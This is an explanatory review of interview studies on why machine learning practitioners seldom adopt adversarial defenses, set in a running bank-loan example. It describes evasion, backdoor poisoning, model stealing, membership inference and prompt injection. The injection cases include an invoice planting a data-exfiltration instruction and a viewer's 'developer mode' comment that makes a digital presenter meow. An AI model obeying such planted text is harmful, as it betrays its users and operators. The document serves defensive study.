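# Why machine learning practitioners do not adopt adversarial defenses

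## Attacks on machine learning models and the defenses against them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine learning model learns or predicts, and of defenses against those attacks. In early work, researchers showed in 2004 how to fool spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a way to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Industry has adopted little of this work. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 practitioners, only one of whom had implemented a defense. Here and below, "practitioner" means a data scientist, data engineer or machine learning engineer who builds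 or runs models in an organization.

### The attacks

A bank might use a model to predict credit scores and let clients query it over the internet. A client submits figures on income, debts and property, and the model returns a score. One practitioner in the study by Mink and colleagues worked for a firm with a very similar arrangement.

Building and running such a system involves three stages. In data collection and processing, data engineers gather records of past loans and clean them. In model development and evaluation, data scientists fit a model to those records and measure its accuracy on records they held back. In deployment, engineers make the model available to clients through an interface and keep it running. A security team protects the bank's network, accounts and servers.

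An applicant who adjusts the figures in a loan application until the model returns a better score is practicing evasion, and the adjusted application is an adversarial example. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the adjustment. If *f* is the model, *x* the honest application and *t* the result the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, usually by following the model's gradient, which shows how strongly each input figure affects the output. An attacker without a copy can send queries and observe how the score changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers developed most of these techniques on images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. A loan application is harder to alter because the changed figures must still look plausible together, but researchers have built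 evasion attacks on financial data too.

Poisoning attacks a model through its training data. If a bank retrains its loan approval model on new records every few months, anyone who can add or alter those records can change the model. Some poisoning lowers accuracy overall, while targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen cases. A backdoor ties a pattern, such as a particular employer's name, to approval, so that the model approves applications with that name and behaves normally on the rest.

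In model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, a competitor sends many queries to a bank's model, records the scores and trains its own model on the pairs. The copy can differ internally from the original as long as it gives nearly the same answers. The bank loses the advantage it paid for, and the competitor can use the copy to develop evasion attacks undisturbed.

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker already has somebody's record and wants to know whether the bank trained its model on it. Models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, so a simple version of the attack measures the model's error on the record and guesses "yes" if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training data. A correct "yes" reveals that the person once borrowed from the bank or, if the model was trained on patients with a rare disease,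 that the person was diagnosed with it.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and data in one stream of text, so a sentence in the data can work as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types that sentence. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants it in a document, web page or email that the model later reads, and the user is often the victim. For example, if a bank's assistant reads clients' documents, an invoice from a fraudulent supplier might contain an instruction to send account details to an outside address.

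An attack can enter the pipeline at one stage and do its damage at another. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) drew each attack as an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the step it affects. A backdoor has one of the longer arrows. Mink and colleagues point out that it enters during data collection and has to be stopped there or during model development, but its effect appears only in production. The engineers who notice the wrong outputs may therefore have never seen the training data.

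### The defenses

An adversarial defense is a measure specifically against these attacks. The main kinds differ considerably in what they require of an organization.

Engineers can check data for poisoned records before training begins. Such records tend to differ from ordinary ones, so an engineer can search for outliers, or train the model with and without a suspect record and drop the record if including it lowers accuracy. For data from the web, the publisher can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, which lets the downloader confirm that nobody has changed the contents. These checks work best against an attacker who controls a large share of the data, and a few carefully made records with correct labels are hard for a filter to detect.

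Robust training, also called adversarial training, changes the model itself. The data scientist repeatedly attacks the model during training, adds the adversarial examples to the data with their correct labels, and continues training. The finished model has higher robust accuracy (the share of correct predictions on attacked inputs) but usually lower clean accuracy (the share on ordinary inputs), and it takes more computation to train.

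Unlike robust training, certified defenses can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the model's answer. One such defense, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the input barely changes how often each answer appears, so one can calculate how large a change would have to be before it could alter the result. The guarantee holds for only some inputs and doesn't cover larger changes. Formal verification instead checks the network's behavior by mathematical proof, but it scales poorly to large models.

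Differentially private training limits how much any one record can influence the model. The most common version caps each record's contribution to every update and then adds random noise. A parameter called epsilon sets the strength of the protection. A smaller epsilon generally means more noise, and it lets an attacker learn less about whether a given record was in the training data. Differentially private training therefore provably limits membership inference, but it does not defend against model stealing because it protects the training data, not the model.

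Query monitoring does not change the model. The operator caps the number of queries per client, watches for sequences that look like an attack (hundreds of nearly identical applications, for instance) and cuts off clients that send them. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) recommend such cutoffs because, they argue, attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt. But NIST warns that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around query limits.

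The most familiar defense for language models is the guardrail, a separate filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs. The filter is often a language model too, so the same sort of attack can defeat it, and it may fail on the same inputs that fool the main model.

Developers can also limit what a model may access, on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed. For example, a bank could let its assistant read one client's account but give it no means of moving money. It could also have one model read untrusted documents and pass a few fixed fields to a second model, the only one with access to the accounts.

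The division of labor below follows from the stage at which each defense acts. At a small company, one person may hold several of these roles.

| Defense | Main target | Stage that changes | Who would normally do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Poisoning | Data collection and processing | Data engineer |
| Robust training | Evasion | Model development | Data scientist |
| Certified defenses | Evasion, in some versions poisoning | Model development; for smoothing, deployment as well | Data scientist, with a deployment engineer |
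| Differentially private training | Membership inference | Model development | Data scientist |
| Query monitoring | Model stealing, evasion by repeated queries | Deployment | Deployment engineer and security team |
| Guardrails | Prompt injection | Deployment | Deployment engineer |
| Limits on access | Prompt injection | System design and deployment | Deployment engineer and security team |

Robust training, smoothing and differentially private training all alter the model's predictions, so each can make the product worse for honest clients. Query monitoring and access limits don't change the predictions, but they have other drawbacks, such as locking out a legitimate client or limiting what an assistant can do. The claim that defenses are "too expensive" therefore needs to be tested separately for each defense.

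### What counts as a defense

General security controls, such as passwords, encryption and access control, protect the computers and accounts around a model. They keep an outsider off a bank's servers, but they do not stop a paying client with a valid login from copying the bank's model through ordinary queries. NIST likewise limits adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems, and classes attacks on the underlying platforms as traditional cybersecurity.

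Adversarial defenses are not always clearly distinct from ordinary security measures. Access control on training data also hinders poisoning, and limiting what an assistant can access applies an old security principle to a new component. A reasonable working rule is to call a measure an adversarial defense when an organization adopts it because of attacks on the model.

Governance measures such as documentation, guidelines and incident response plans set out who should do what, and they may lead an organization to adopt defenses later. They seldom make a model harder to attack on their own, although a loan officer who reviews every large approval might well catch an adversarial example.

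Studies of whether practitioners adopt defenses differ in what they ask about. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) counted how many approaches to securing their systems each respondent ticked from a list: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each organization and recorded a yes or a no to the question "Do you secure your ML systems today". Mink and colleagues interviewed individuals and gave them a definition of adversarial machine learning before discussing defenses.

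If the bank documented its models, had staff review large loans, kept an incident response plan and encrypted its data, but did nothing else, it would score three out of seven on the list that Grosse and colleagues used. It could also truthfully answer "yes" to the question that Siva Kumar and colleagues asked. But a data scientist there who was asked about defenses against evasion or model stealing would have none to report. Adoption rates can therefore differ between studies even where practice is the same, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what question was asked.

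### Five explanations, and the case for doing without

The research offers five explanations for why a bank might have no adversarial defense for a model that is open to queries, and each predicts different evidence.

1. **Practitioners regard security as another field.** A data scientist who thinks of attacks as the security team's subject has no reason to read about robust training. If this matters, people who have studied the attacks should deploy more defenses than people who have not.
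2. **Nobody gives them a mandate or a budget.** A mandate is an explicit requirement, from a manager, a client or the law, to do a task, with authority to spend time on it. If this is the obstacle, even well-informed practitioners will leave defenses out until somebody asks for them.
3. **Defenses cost accuracy and speed.** In that case query limits should be fairly common where robust training is rare.
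4. **The threats seem irrelevant to their systems.** Adoption should then follow exposure, with more defenses where strangers can query the model or supply its data.
5. **No team owns the task.** Defenses that fit inside one team should then fare better than those that need several, and people in the same company should disagree about who is responsible.

Studies rarely test all five explanations together. For example, in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals whether time, money, accuracy and performance matter for adopting security practices, which covers budget and cost but not ownership. One explanation can also lead to another. A practitioner who thinks an attack is irrelevant will not ask for a budget to stop it, and a manager who never hears the request will not assign the task to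 anyone. The reason a person gives in an interview may therefore be only the last in a series of causes.

Evtimov and colleagues give grounds for doubting that the five items on the list are failures. They had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and they concluded that the adversarial examples researchers most often study are not a significant concern in practice. Most real attackers cannot make tiny, precise changes to a model's input, and they don't have to keep their changes tiny. They are more likely to use cruder methods, and the published defenses give no guarantee against those. The bank's applicant, for example, can lie about income. A bank might be right not to use robust training against small changes, because it would not catch the lie and could make scores less accurate for everyone else.

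Evtimov and colleagues still want organizations to defend their systems, starting with threat modeling, which means working out who might attack, how, and for what gain. They would then have organizations make attacks difficult enough that they are no longer worth attempting. On that view, an organization can reasonably forgo a particular defense after weighing the risk, but doing so without that assessment is much harder to justify. Their case also predates the spread of language-model assistants. An attacker can carry out prompt injection by placing a sentence where the model will read it, without making a tiny, precise change to an input. A bank that has good reason to skip robust training therefore still needs to limit what its assistant can do.

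## Interviews on what practitioners know and what they regard as their field

The interviews by Mink and colleagues are the most detailed evidence on why practitioners do not use adversarial defenses. Nearly half of the 21 participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and several considered security a separate field from their own. How widely these findings apply depends on whom the researchers interviewed and how they questioned them.

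### How the researchers ran the interviews

The researchers recruited on Upwork, a platform where companies hire freelancers, and posted the interview as a job that paid $89 for 90 minutes. Applicants needed at least a year's experience gathering data or developing predictive models for a company. The posting did not mention security or privacy, since that might have drawn people who already cared about the subject. Of the 23 people invited, two lacked the required experience, which left 21 interviews averaging 80 minutes. Participants had between one and 14 years of experience and lived on five continents. Their work included forecasting sales, transcribing conference calls and valuing real estate.

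Interviewers asked about each person's training and learning habits, then about their current project and general security, and only then about adversarial machine learning. Anyone who mentioned attacks before that did so unprompted. Participants had to explain "adversarial machine learning" in their own words before hearing a definition. Some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique in which two models train against each other to produce realistic data.

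Mink and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents practitioners in general. Data scientists on Upwork tend to be young and male, and people may misremember their own work or describe it too favorably. The researchers wanted to identify obstacles rather than measure how common each one is, so "nearly half" means nearly half of the 21 people they interviewed, not of the industry.

The study also set out to find barriers to defenses, which assumes that the participants' systems needed defending. Because only one participant had implemented a defense, the researchers had almost nobody to compare the others with. Practitioners who deploy defenses may also have taken no course on the subject and have no expert colleague to ask.

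### Why so few had come across the subject

Nobody can keep up with everything published on machine learning. One participant (P10), a research scientist with 13 years of experience, thought that what people come across is partly a coincidence. Participants mostly learned what a project, a compliance rule or a degree required, and this almost never included attacks on models.

Clients and managers usually set a project's requirements, and participants doubted that either group knew or cared about adversarial attacks. Compliance training covered passwords, access to code and data, and phishing. P15 had also earned certifications to convince big clients that the company took data privacy seriously, but no participant had encountered adversarial machine learning in such courses. Mink and colleagues knew of no certification in the subject when they wrote, so a client could not have demanded one.

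A few participants had come across the subject at university, all of them in master's programs. The three who had taken courses on it could each name at least one threat, but none could describe a defense in concrete terms. No participant had encountered it in an online course, although many, especially those without a technical degree, had learned much of their machine learning that way.

Research papers were the main source for anyone who wanted to learn more, but participants found them difficult. P02 had to read a paper three or four times to understand it. P07 guessed that one in ten practitioners could read academic papers, and P03 complained that papers rarely explain whether a technique is feasible in practice. Podcasts and blogs were easier to follow but covered attacks more than defenses. P03 had heard a podcast about fooling image detection, but "not in the context of like my own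 work".

Participants often started learning about other topics from a blog post and then read more deeply, but none reported doing so with adversarial machine learning. The difficulty of the papers can't fully explain this, because practitioners work through difficult papers on other topics when they need to for a project. Mink and colleagues suspect that the attacks seemed irrelevant to participants' jobs, or that the blog posts offered nothing to follow up.

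Participants relied on colleagues to recommend courses and explain papers, but only P07 worked with machine learning security specialists. P13's company held lunchtime talks where staff heard about other teams' work, but as far as P13 knew, none had ever dealt with security.

Several participants believed that security is about data and has little to do with models. P05 said that data should not leak but could not think of a danger specific to models. P02 knew about security "at data level" but had not heard of it at the model level before. These participants took care of the training records but did not realize that a model can reveal something about the records it learned from.

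### What participants could tell about their own systems

Only one participant had tested a model for adversarial weaknesses before release, and none monitored a deployed model for attacks. Many tested their models and some monitored them, but for other reasons. The usual metrics measure clean accuracy, not robust accuracy.

P05 challenged colleagues to break new models and promised a treat to anyone who did. People who type in odd values by hand may well find careless mistakes, such as a model that cannot handle negative numbers, but they are unlikely to find the small changes that an attacker computes. P15's team compared current data with data from a month earlier. This comparison could expose clumsy poisoning, but probably not a few altered queries among many normal ones. P10 investigated when clients reported errors, but an applicant who has tricked a model into giving a better score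 has no reason to report it.

If a practitioner with this kind of monitoring says that nobody has attacked the model, that is weak evidence that no attack occurred. There may have been no attempt, but an attack may also have gone unnoticed.

Even participants who knew about the attacks could misjudge them. P15 worked for a data science contractor that offered its models through an online interface. P15 considered adversarial examples a concern, but thought an attack "can only happen on the backend of our company", meaning on the servers behind the interface, where an intruder would have to alter the company's data. P15 saw little to worry about because breaking in would be difficult and an intruder who managed it would cause bigger problems anyway.

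The premise is wrong because evasion only requires changing the input, which any user of the interface can do. They can find an input that works by sending repeated queries.

Mink and colleagues conclude from P15's description that the system was vulnerable, but they did not test this by attacking it. The risk may have been small, for example if no client stood to gain from a wrong output. But P15 had not asked who might gain, and by the same reasoning would have judged a system safe even if its users had a strong incentive to cheat.

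P08, a data scientist and manager in banking, worked for the firm that resembled the bank in the earlier examples. The firm's clients could query models built on sensitive financial data. P08 worried most about data breaches and trusted the security team to be "a first line of defense before it comes to our space".

That arrangement makes sense against an intruder, but a dishonest client already has access from the firm. If the client attempted membership inference, a team guarding the network would see only a customer using the service. Mink and colleagues point out that such a firm needs techniques designed for these attacks, such as differentially private training, and that work would fall to data scientists on P08's side. A security team could help with query monitoring, but P08 had never worked on a project with the team and was in a poor position to know whether it did.

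Both participants assumed that an attacker has to break in, as in most ordinary security incidents. Bieringer and colleagues found the same assumption in a separate group of 15 practitioners at European start-ups, most of whom had doctorates. One participant at a healthcare company thought that evasion required knowledge of the company's keys, and a colleague there believed membership inference was possible "only if you break in". A participant at a retail company expected a poisoner to need to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an attacker could have uploaded bad data as a user. Advanced education evidently does not prevent this mistake, which may come naturally to people who know security mainly from courses on passwords and phishing.

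A short explanation may not correct practitioners' misconceptions about adversarial attacks. Toward the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues defined the attacks and gave several examples, but some participants promptly formed the same misconceptions about who could carry them out and what would stop them. Clearing these up took a detailed discussion. A brief awareness course could therefore leave practitioners confident that they understand the attacks but still looking for them in the wrong place.

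### The participant who saw attacks all the time

P07, a data scientist with six years of experience, worked as a defense contractor on classified military data and said of adversarial attacks that "we see it all the time". No other participant could recall an assigned task that explicitly included such attacks. Even in defense work, the requirement to consider attacks often did not come from clients. P07's team had to persuade private data suppliers that the attacks were real; the suppliers' engineers vaguely remembered reading a paper on the subject.

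P07's experience fits the idea that people defend their systems when somebody attacks them. But P13, who had also done military work, on radar for a contractor, called "computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields". Working on military systems is evidently not enough to change a practitioner's outlook. Unlike P13, P07 encountered attacks regularly and had expert colleagues, but a single case cannot show which of those mattered more. Mink and colleagues also do not say whether P07 was the participant who had implemented a defense.

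P07 did not blame commercial companies for worrying less. P07 said that the subject sounds like a "boogeyman" to many engineers, and that a company like Facebook has other concerns, such as keeping people on its platform. P07, the participant with the most experience of attacks, thus accepted that the need for defenses depends on who the adversary is, as Evtimov and colleagues also argue.

### Ignorance, professional identity or division of labor

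A practitioner who says that security is "not my field" may not know that security overlaps with machine learning, may know but not want to work on it, or may reasonably expect a better-qualified colleague to handle it. Teaching helps only those who don't know about the overlap.

Some participants clearly had not known about the attacks. After hearing about them, P14, an engineer who worked on classifying oil and gas reserves, called the subject important and talked about looking for courses. Several others wanted to learn more. Their interest is encouraging, but they were speaking to researchers who had just explained why the subject matters, and the study did not check whether anyone took a course.

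Others heard the same explanation and remained uninterested. P13 still considered security a separate field, and Mink and colleagues report that some participants did not want to pursue it because it was outside their expertise. Their reluctance seems to have been a matter of professional identity, so a better tutorial would probably not change their minds, though an instruction from a manager might.

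Some participants in the study by Mink and colleagues said that model security was a job for security or IT staff. When Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at start-ups remotely, four placed responsibility for attacks on models elsewhere, such as with other teams or the client. But the researchers found no such tendency with ordinary security. Participants accepted that passwords, servers and software libraries were under threat and thought about how to protect them. A general habit of leaving security to others therefore can't explain the start-up results. Doubt about the threat may explain more, since seven of the 15 questioned whether real attackers had the motive or ability to attack models.

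Whether security staff could take on the work depends partly on what they know. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centers, the units that watch an organization's systems for attacks, about using language models in their own work. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers presented five risks, including invented answers and leaks of sensitive data. They deliberately left out attack techniques such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept bringing these up.

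All of the security staff interviewed had experience with language models, because the researchers required it, so other security staff may know less. They were also talking about tools they use themselves, and may not protect the models that a data science team builds elsewhere in the company. But the finding suggests that security staff could take charge of some defenses, such as query monitoring or limits on what an assistant may access. A security team cannot add robust training or differentially private training from outside, so if data scientists decline this work as outside their field, nobody else is in a position to do it.

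### People who build with language models

Participants in Mink and colleagues' 2023 study mostly built predictive models. Since then, language models have brought in many developers who never train a model. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 28 independent developers in China who build AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks using other software. The developers worked alone or in small groups, outside any company, and only one had a background in security or privacy.

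One of the 28 developers interviewed brought up prompt injection without being asked and compared it to older attacks on databases. Eight recognized that somebody might use crafted prompts to extract an agent's knowledge or instructions. Eleven did not know of evasion or of attempts to reverse-engineer a model, even when asked directly. One developer said that a viewer had typed "developer mode" into the comments and told a digital presenter that it was a cat, and the presenter began to meow. The developers mostly worried about harmful content and false answers, which users notice and complain about.

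Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a broad awareness of threats among machine learning practitioners, citing Mink and colleagues among others. But nearly half of the participants in Mink's study had not heard of adversarial machine learning, so the contrast is probably weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. A developer in the Chinese study had learned to counter prompt injection through company training, whereas no participant in the earlier study had met the subject in a company course, which looks like progress.

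Independent developers have no security department to rely on, so they are a useful test of the division-of-labor explanation. Most initially accepted that security was their own responsibility, but ten of the 28 then assigned much of it to others, mainly platforms and model providers. One developer said that if something went wrong on a cloud service, "that's their problems and responsibilities". Nine put security off until the product had grown or a concrete threat appeared.

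This is partly reasonable, because a developer who rents a model cannot retrain it, and the provider is much better placed to make it resist injected instructions. But the developer still decides what the agent may access. Ten developers restricted their agents to fixed workflows for reliability, because they did not trust the model to act sensibly on its own. The restriction should also limit what an attacker can do. Bieringer and colleagues had found something similar at the start-ups, where three participants had people check a model's work for reasons unrelated to security. Practitioners can therefore have some protection without thinking of it as a defense, and they may not mention it when an interviewer asks about defenses.

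Knowing about incidents involving AI tools may not be enough to change practitioners' habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) covers 201 developers who use AI agents to write code. Of these, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving such agents, but they were no more careful than the rest when approving an agent's actions. The analysis accounted for how often and how long each person had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving most types of action without close review more often than the others did. However, approving a command is a different task from defending a model, and a comparison between people cannot show how any one of them would have behaved without the knowledge.

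Training in security may affect what people worry about. In their survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that education or work experience in security was associated with concern about adversarial attacks, while a background in machine learning was not. With so few people, this difference is fragile. The p-value, the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance, was 0.035 for work in security and 0.056 for work in machine learning. The survey measured concern, and practitioners who are concerned about attacks may still not deploy defenses.

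In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of privacy, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues report on interviews held in the summer of 2024 with 25 developers in Europe who build or integrate generative AI systems. All but one had a master's degree or a doctorate. The participants were familiar with most of the available privacy protections, and several called differential privacy the "gold standard", but they reported very little use of these protections beyond a few methods such as anonymization. Some may have read up on the subject because they received the questions in advance, but that would not explain why so few used what they knew.

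Klymenko and colleagues also asked participants to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency. Only one person put attacks that infer or reconstruct training data first, and these came last on average, although the averages ranged only from 2.72 (most urgent) to 3.28. Five participants said such attacks are difficult to carry out and not very common, and another said they matter less in controlled environments than in public systems. These developers knew about the attacks and did not treat them as outside their field. They had made a judgment about risk, which may or may not have been correct for their own systems. One of them thought companies could handle leaks of training data well enough with techniques such as differential privacy, provided they "are not in a hurry to push out models".

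## Interviews on responsibility, time and money

Practitioners seldom set their own deadlines. A data scientist may understand the attacks but have no time to defend against them, no money for help and no authority over the data or the finished product. Researchers have been interviewing practitioners about these obstacles since at least 2020.

### What 28 organizations reported in 2020

Later interview studies build on one that Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2020. At each of 28 organizations, they interviewed the people in charge of building models and securing infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. These organizations were more likely than most to be defending their models in 2020. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, and all were familiar with the Security Development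 Lifecycle, a common procedure for building security checks into each stage of writing software.

All 28 organizations considered the security of their AI systems important to the business. But when asked whether they currently secured those systems, 22 said no, three said yes, and three government organizations gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction reports instead that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools. The two figures agree if the three government organizations count as lacking tools, but the paper does not explain the difference.

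Only six organizations, all of them large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to the problem. At least 12 of the 18 large organizations were therefore not ready, although they could presumably have afforded to hire someone. One security analyst worried most about targeted phishing and malware, and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Those priorities were defensible for an organization with a limited security budget in 2020.

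Many respondents expected their suppliers to have dealt with adversarial attacks already. Sixteen organizations built models with software libraries called frameworks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and ten used machine learning services from cloud providers. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in the frameworks resisted attacks. These analysts were used to ordinary software, which they expected large companies to test thoroughly before release. A respondent who rented a cloud service likewise expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

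The assumption about frameworks is mistaken. A framework supplies the code that fits a model to data, but how easily an attacker can fool or poison the model depends largely on the data and on how the developer trains it. Two banks could use the same version of PyTorch and train models that differ greatly in robustness. Relying on a cloud provider is more reasonable, because the provider often trains the model itself and may be the only party able to retrain it, but it does not know which of a bank's clients have a reason to cheat.

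Where two different people held these jobs, the researchers could have tested whether they agreed on who is responsible. But they published only one answer per organization, so readers can't see any disagreement between a developer and a security specialist. Microsoft also sells cloud services, so respondents may have been more willing to ask its staff for guidance than to ask an academic.

### Where practitioners place responsibility

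When Mink and colleagues asked their 21 participants who was responsible for security, some could not name anyone. P02 said no particular person was responsible, and P09 had never worked at a company where anyone cared about protecting models. Only one participant reported a team dedicated to attacks on models.

When no one was responsible, some participants acted on their own. P20 removed private information from a dataset without being asked, and P06 spoke of "a code of honor". Others did only what their role required. P14 followed company rules and P11 followed company protocols, so both might well have worked on defenses if a rule had required it.

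Several participants said that defending models was someone else's responsibility. P17 thought it was the security programmer's job, P11 left it to security or IT staff, and P01 considered any resulting bug a matter for web developers. A web developer can limit how often a client queries a model, but cannot make the model itself harder to fool.

P20 had cleaned the data without being asked, but thought the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. Someone can do this work without being accountable for the damage. However, an owner who has never heard of membership inference will not tell anyone to prevent it.

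Bieringer and colleagues found that some start-up practitioners passed responsibility to other teams or the client. These practitioners all worked at companies with fewer than 200 employees, so this does not happen only in large bureaucracies. In a company that small, it should be easy to ask the other team whether it agrees that it is responsible.

Many participants in the study by Mink and colleagues knew little about the stages of work before or after their own. P14 was seldom involved in gathering data, and P02 did not know whether data engineers took any security measures. P13, who worked on the data side, knew little about the models that others would build from it. The researchers recruited on a freelancing platform, and a freelancer probably sees less of a company than a permanent employee does, so these interviews may overstate how isolated practitioners are. P08's team had never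 shared a project with security staff, but at some other companies security staff inspected machine learning systems and tried to break into the infrastructure.

More recent interviews suggest that responsibility is still unclear. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), industry professionals described departments working in isolation and disagreed about who is responsible for an AI system's trustworthiness. Some were certain that the provider is accountable, regardless of who supplied the data or built the parts. Others thought responsibility becomes blurred because so many parties contribute to a system. Technical staff talked mostly about vulnerabilities, while people in marketing or business development left accountability to outside providers or the compliance department. These interviews covered ethics and compliance in general, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial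 defenses.

Specialists also disagree about who is responsible for security. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts, whose consensus was that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One anonymous expert called this "wrong-headed", arguing that nobody expects a system to secure itself, and wanted those who deploy a model to manage its security. If a bank rents a language model, the provider would do most of the security work under the consensus view, whereas the dissenting expert would leave much of it to the bank.

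Cloud contracts have traditionally divided security duties between provider and customer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with developers of AI agents, who often delegate security to the language model through vague prompts, or to end users who cannot fully judge the risks. An instruction to "be careful" with untrusted documents, for example, leaves the decision to the component that a prompt injection targets. The paper presents this delegation as an observation, not an interview finding, but it resembles what Siva Kumar and colleagues heard in 2020 about frameworks and cloud services.

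### How a poisoned record gets through

Ten organizations in the 2020 study chose poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, more than chose any other attack. Poisoning is also harder to stop when responsibility is divided. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples buys some of its loan records from a broker, and someone there adds 200 invented loans to a batch of 100,000. In these records, all 200 borrowers have poor finances, work for the same small employer and repaid on time. The attacker wants a backdoor that makes the model approve anyone who names that employer.

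A data engineer checks the batch for missing values, impossible dates and duplicates. The invented loans pass because they are well formed. It is odd that 200 weak borrowers at one employer all repaid, but an engineer who doesn't know what the model will predict, or from which columns, has little reason to look for such a pattern.

The data scientist uses the records as received. P02 described doing the same with clients' data: "We just get it from [the client] and then we train". Mink and colleagues found that several participants considered their data safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had protected it.

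The data scientist then measures accuracy on records held back from the same batch. Even if the model got every invented loan wrong, accuracy would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. But the model has learned the backdoor pattern, so it predicts that the invented borrowers repaid, and those predictions count as correct.

In production, the deployment engineer sees a model that responds on time and approves about as many loans as before. The attacker's associates apply, name the employer and receive their money, and to the security team they look like ordinary customers using the website. The losses appear months later, when the loans go unpaid, and the collections department handling them has no reason to suspect the training data.

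Each team has done its own job competently. Catching the attack would have required the data engineer to record which supplier each loan came from, and the data scientist to look for small groups of records with an unusually large influence on the model. Failing that, someone in collections would have had to report a cluster of defaults to both of them. Much of this work benefits a team other than the one doing it. If the teams report to different managers, none of those managers can order all of the work.

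Defenses against model stealing should be less affected by this division, because the team that runs the query interface can limit and monitor queries by itself. The interviews provide too little evidence to confirm this, since only one participant had implemented any defense. Giving one developer control of the whole pipeline may not be enough to get defenses adopted. Some of the independent developers in China passed responsibility to outside companies even though they had no separate teams to coordinate.

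### Time, money and accuracy

Participants often complained about deadlines. P17 described projects scheduled so tightly that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". P20 pointed out that a practitioner also needs time to understand a defense before building it. This applies particularly to robust training and differentially private training, which most participants would have had to learn from research papers.

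Hiring a specialist would save that time, but P07, the defense contractor, thought an adequate defense would take three or four very expensive people and cost millions of dollars a year. P07 was the only participant who worked with such specialists and so was best placed to estimate the cost. But that estimate is for a full team defending military systems against frequent attacks. A small company that wants to cap queries, or to stop an assistant from moving money, needs far less.

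Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals about ethics, convenience and money as factors in adopting defenses. Respondents rated ethics highest and money lowest. But employees do not pay for defenses themselves, and few people would tell a researcher that ethics matters little to them. The high rating for convenience is perhaps more informative, because respondents had less reason to exaggerate it. Among the technical factors, they rated accuracy above time and performance.

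The firmest refusal in the interviews by Mink and colleagues was also about accuracy. P11 said that accuracy is very important to a bank because it does not want to lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt and "not the modelers". That position rules out robust training but allows query monitoring. P17 thought customers would accept lower accuracy if the threat could make the whole project collapse.

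The bank's refusal may be sound. If it decides 100,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes. At an average cost of $500 each, robust training would have to prevent more than $500,000 of fraud a year to be worthwhile. A bank that has never looked for evasion cannot do this calculation, because it has no estimate of how much fraud evasion causes.

These answers about time, money and accuracy are weaker evidence because they are mostly predictions of what would get in the way. Nearly all of the participants Mink and colleagues interviewed had never tried to implement a defense, and some had first heard of the attacks earlier in the same interview. Deadlines and budgets are easy obstacles to predict for almost any new task.

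The participants' answers show that they had done little searching for tools. None knew of a tool for defending models. P01 would have looked for a Python package and P13 for a function in Google's cloud. P16 warned that reproducing the results of research papers is never straightforward. Yet in 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues had already listed CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, three toolkits that test a model by attacking it. A developer assigned to test a model would probably have found at least one. Turning a test result into a working defense is harder, and P16's warning applies more to that step.

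Developers still often lack clear, practical advice on defenses, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks a curated collection of tools and teaching materials first for cost-effectiveness. According to the agenda, organizations are also adding language models to their products faster than security teams can evaluate the new ways to attack them. If so, the security teams to whom some data scientists pass the work are short of time too.

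### Teams that test models but cannot get them fixed

Some companies assign a red team to attack their own AI systems and a blue team to defend them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or were closely involved in it, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. Most of them looked for harmful content in the output of generative models, so the study provides little evidence about evasion or poisoning. It does show what can happen when a company assigns people to test its systems but gives them little power.

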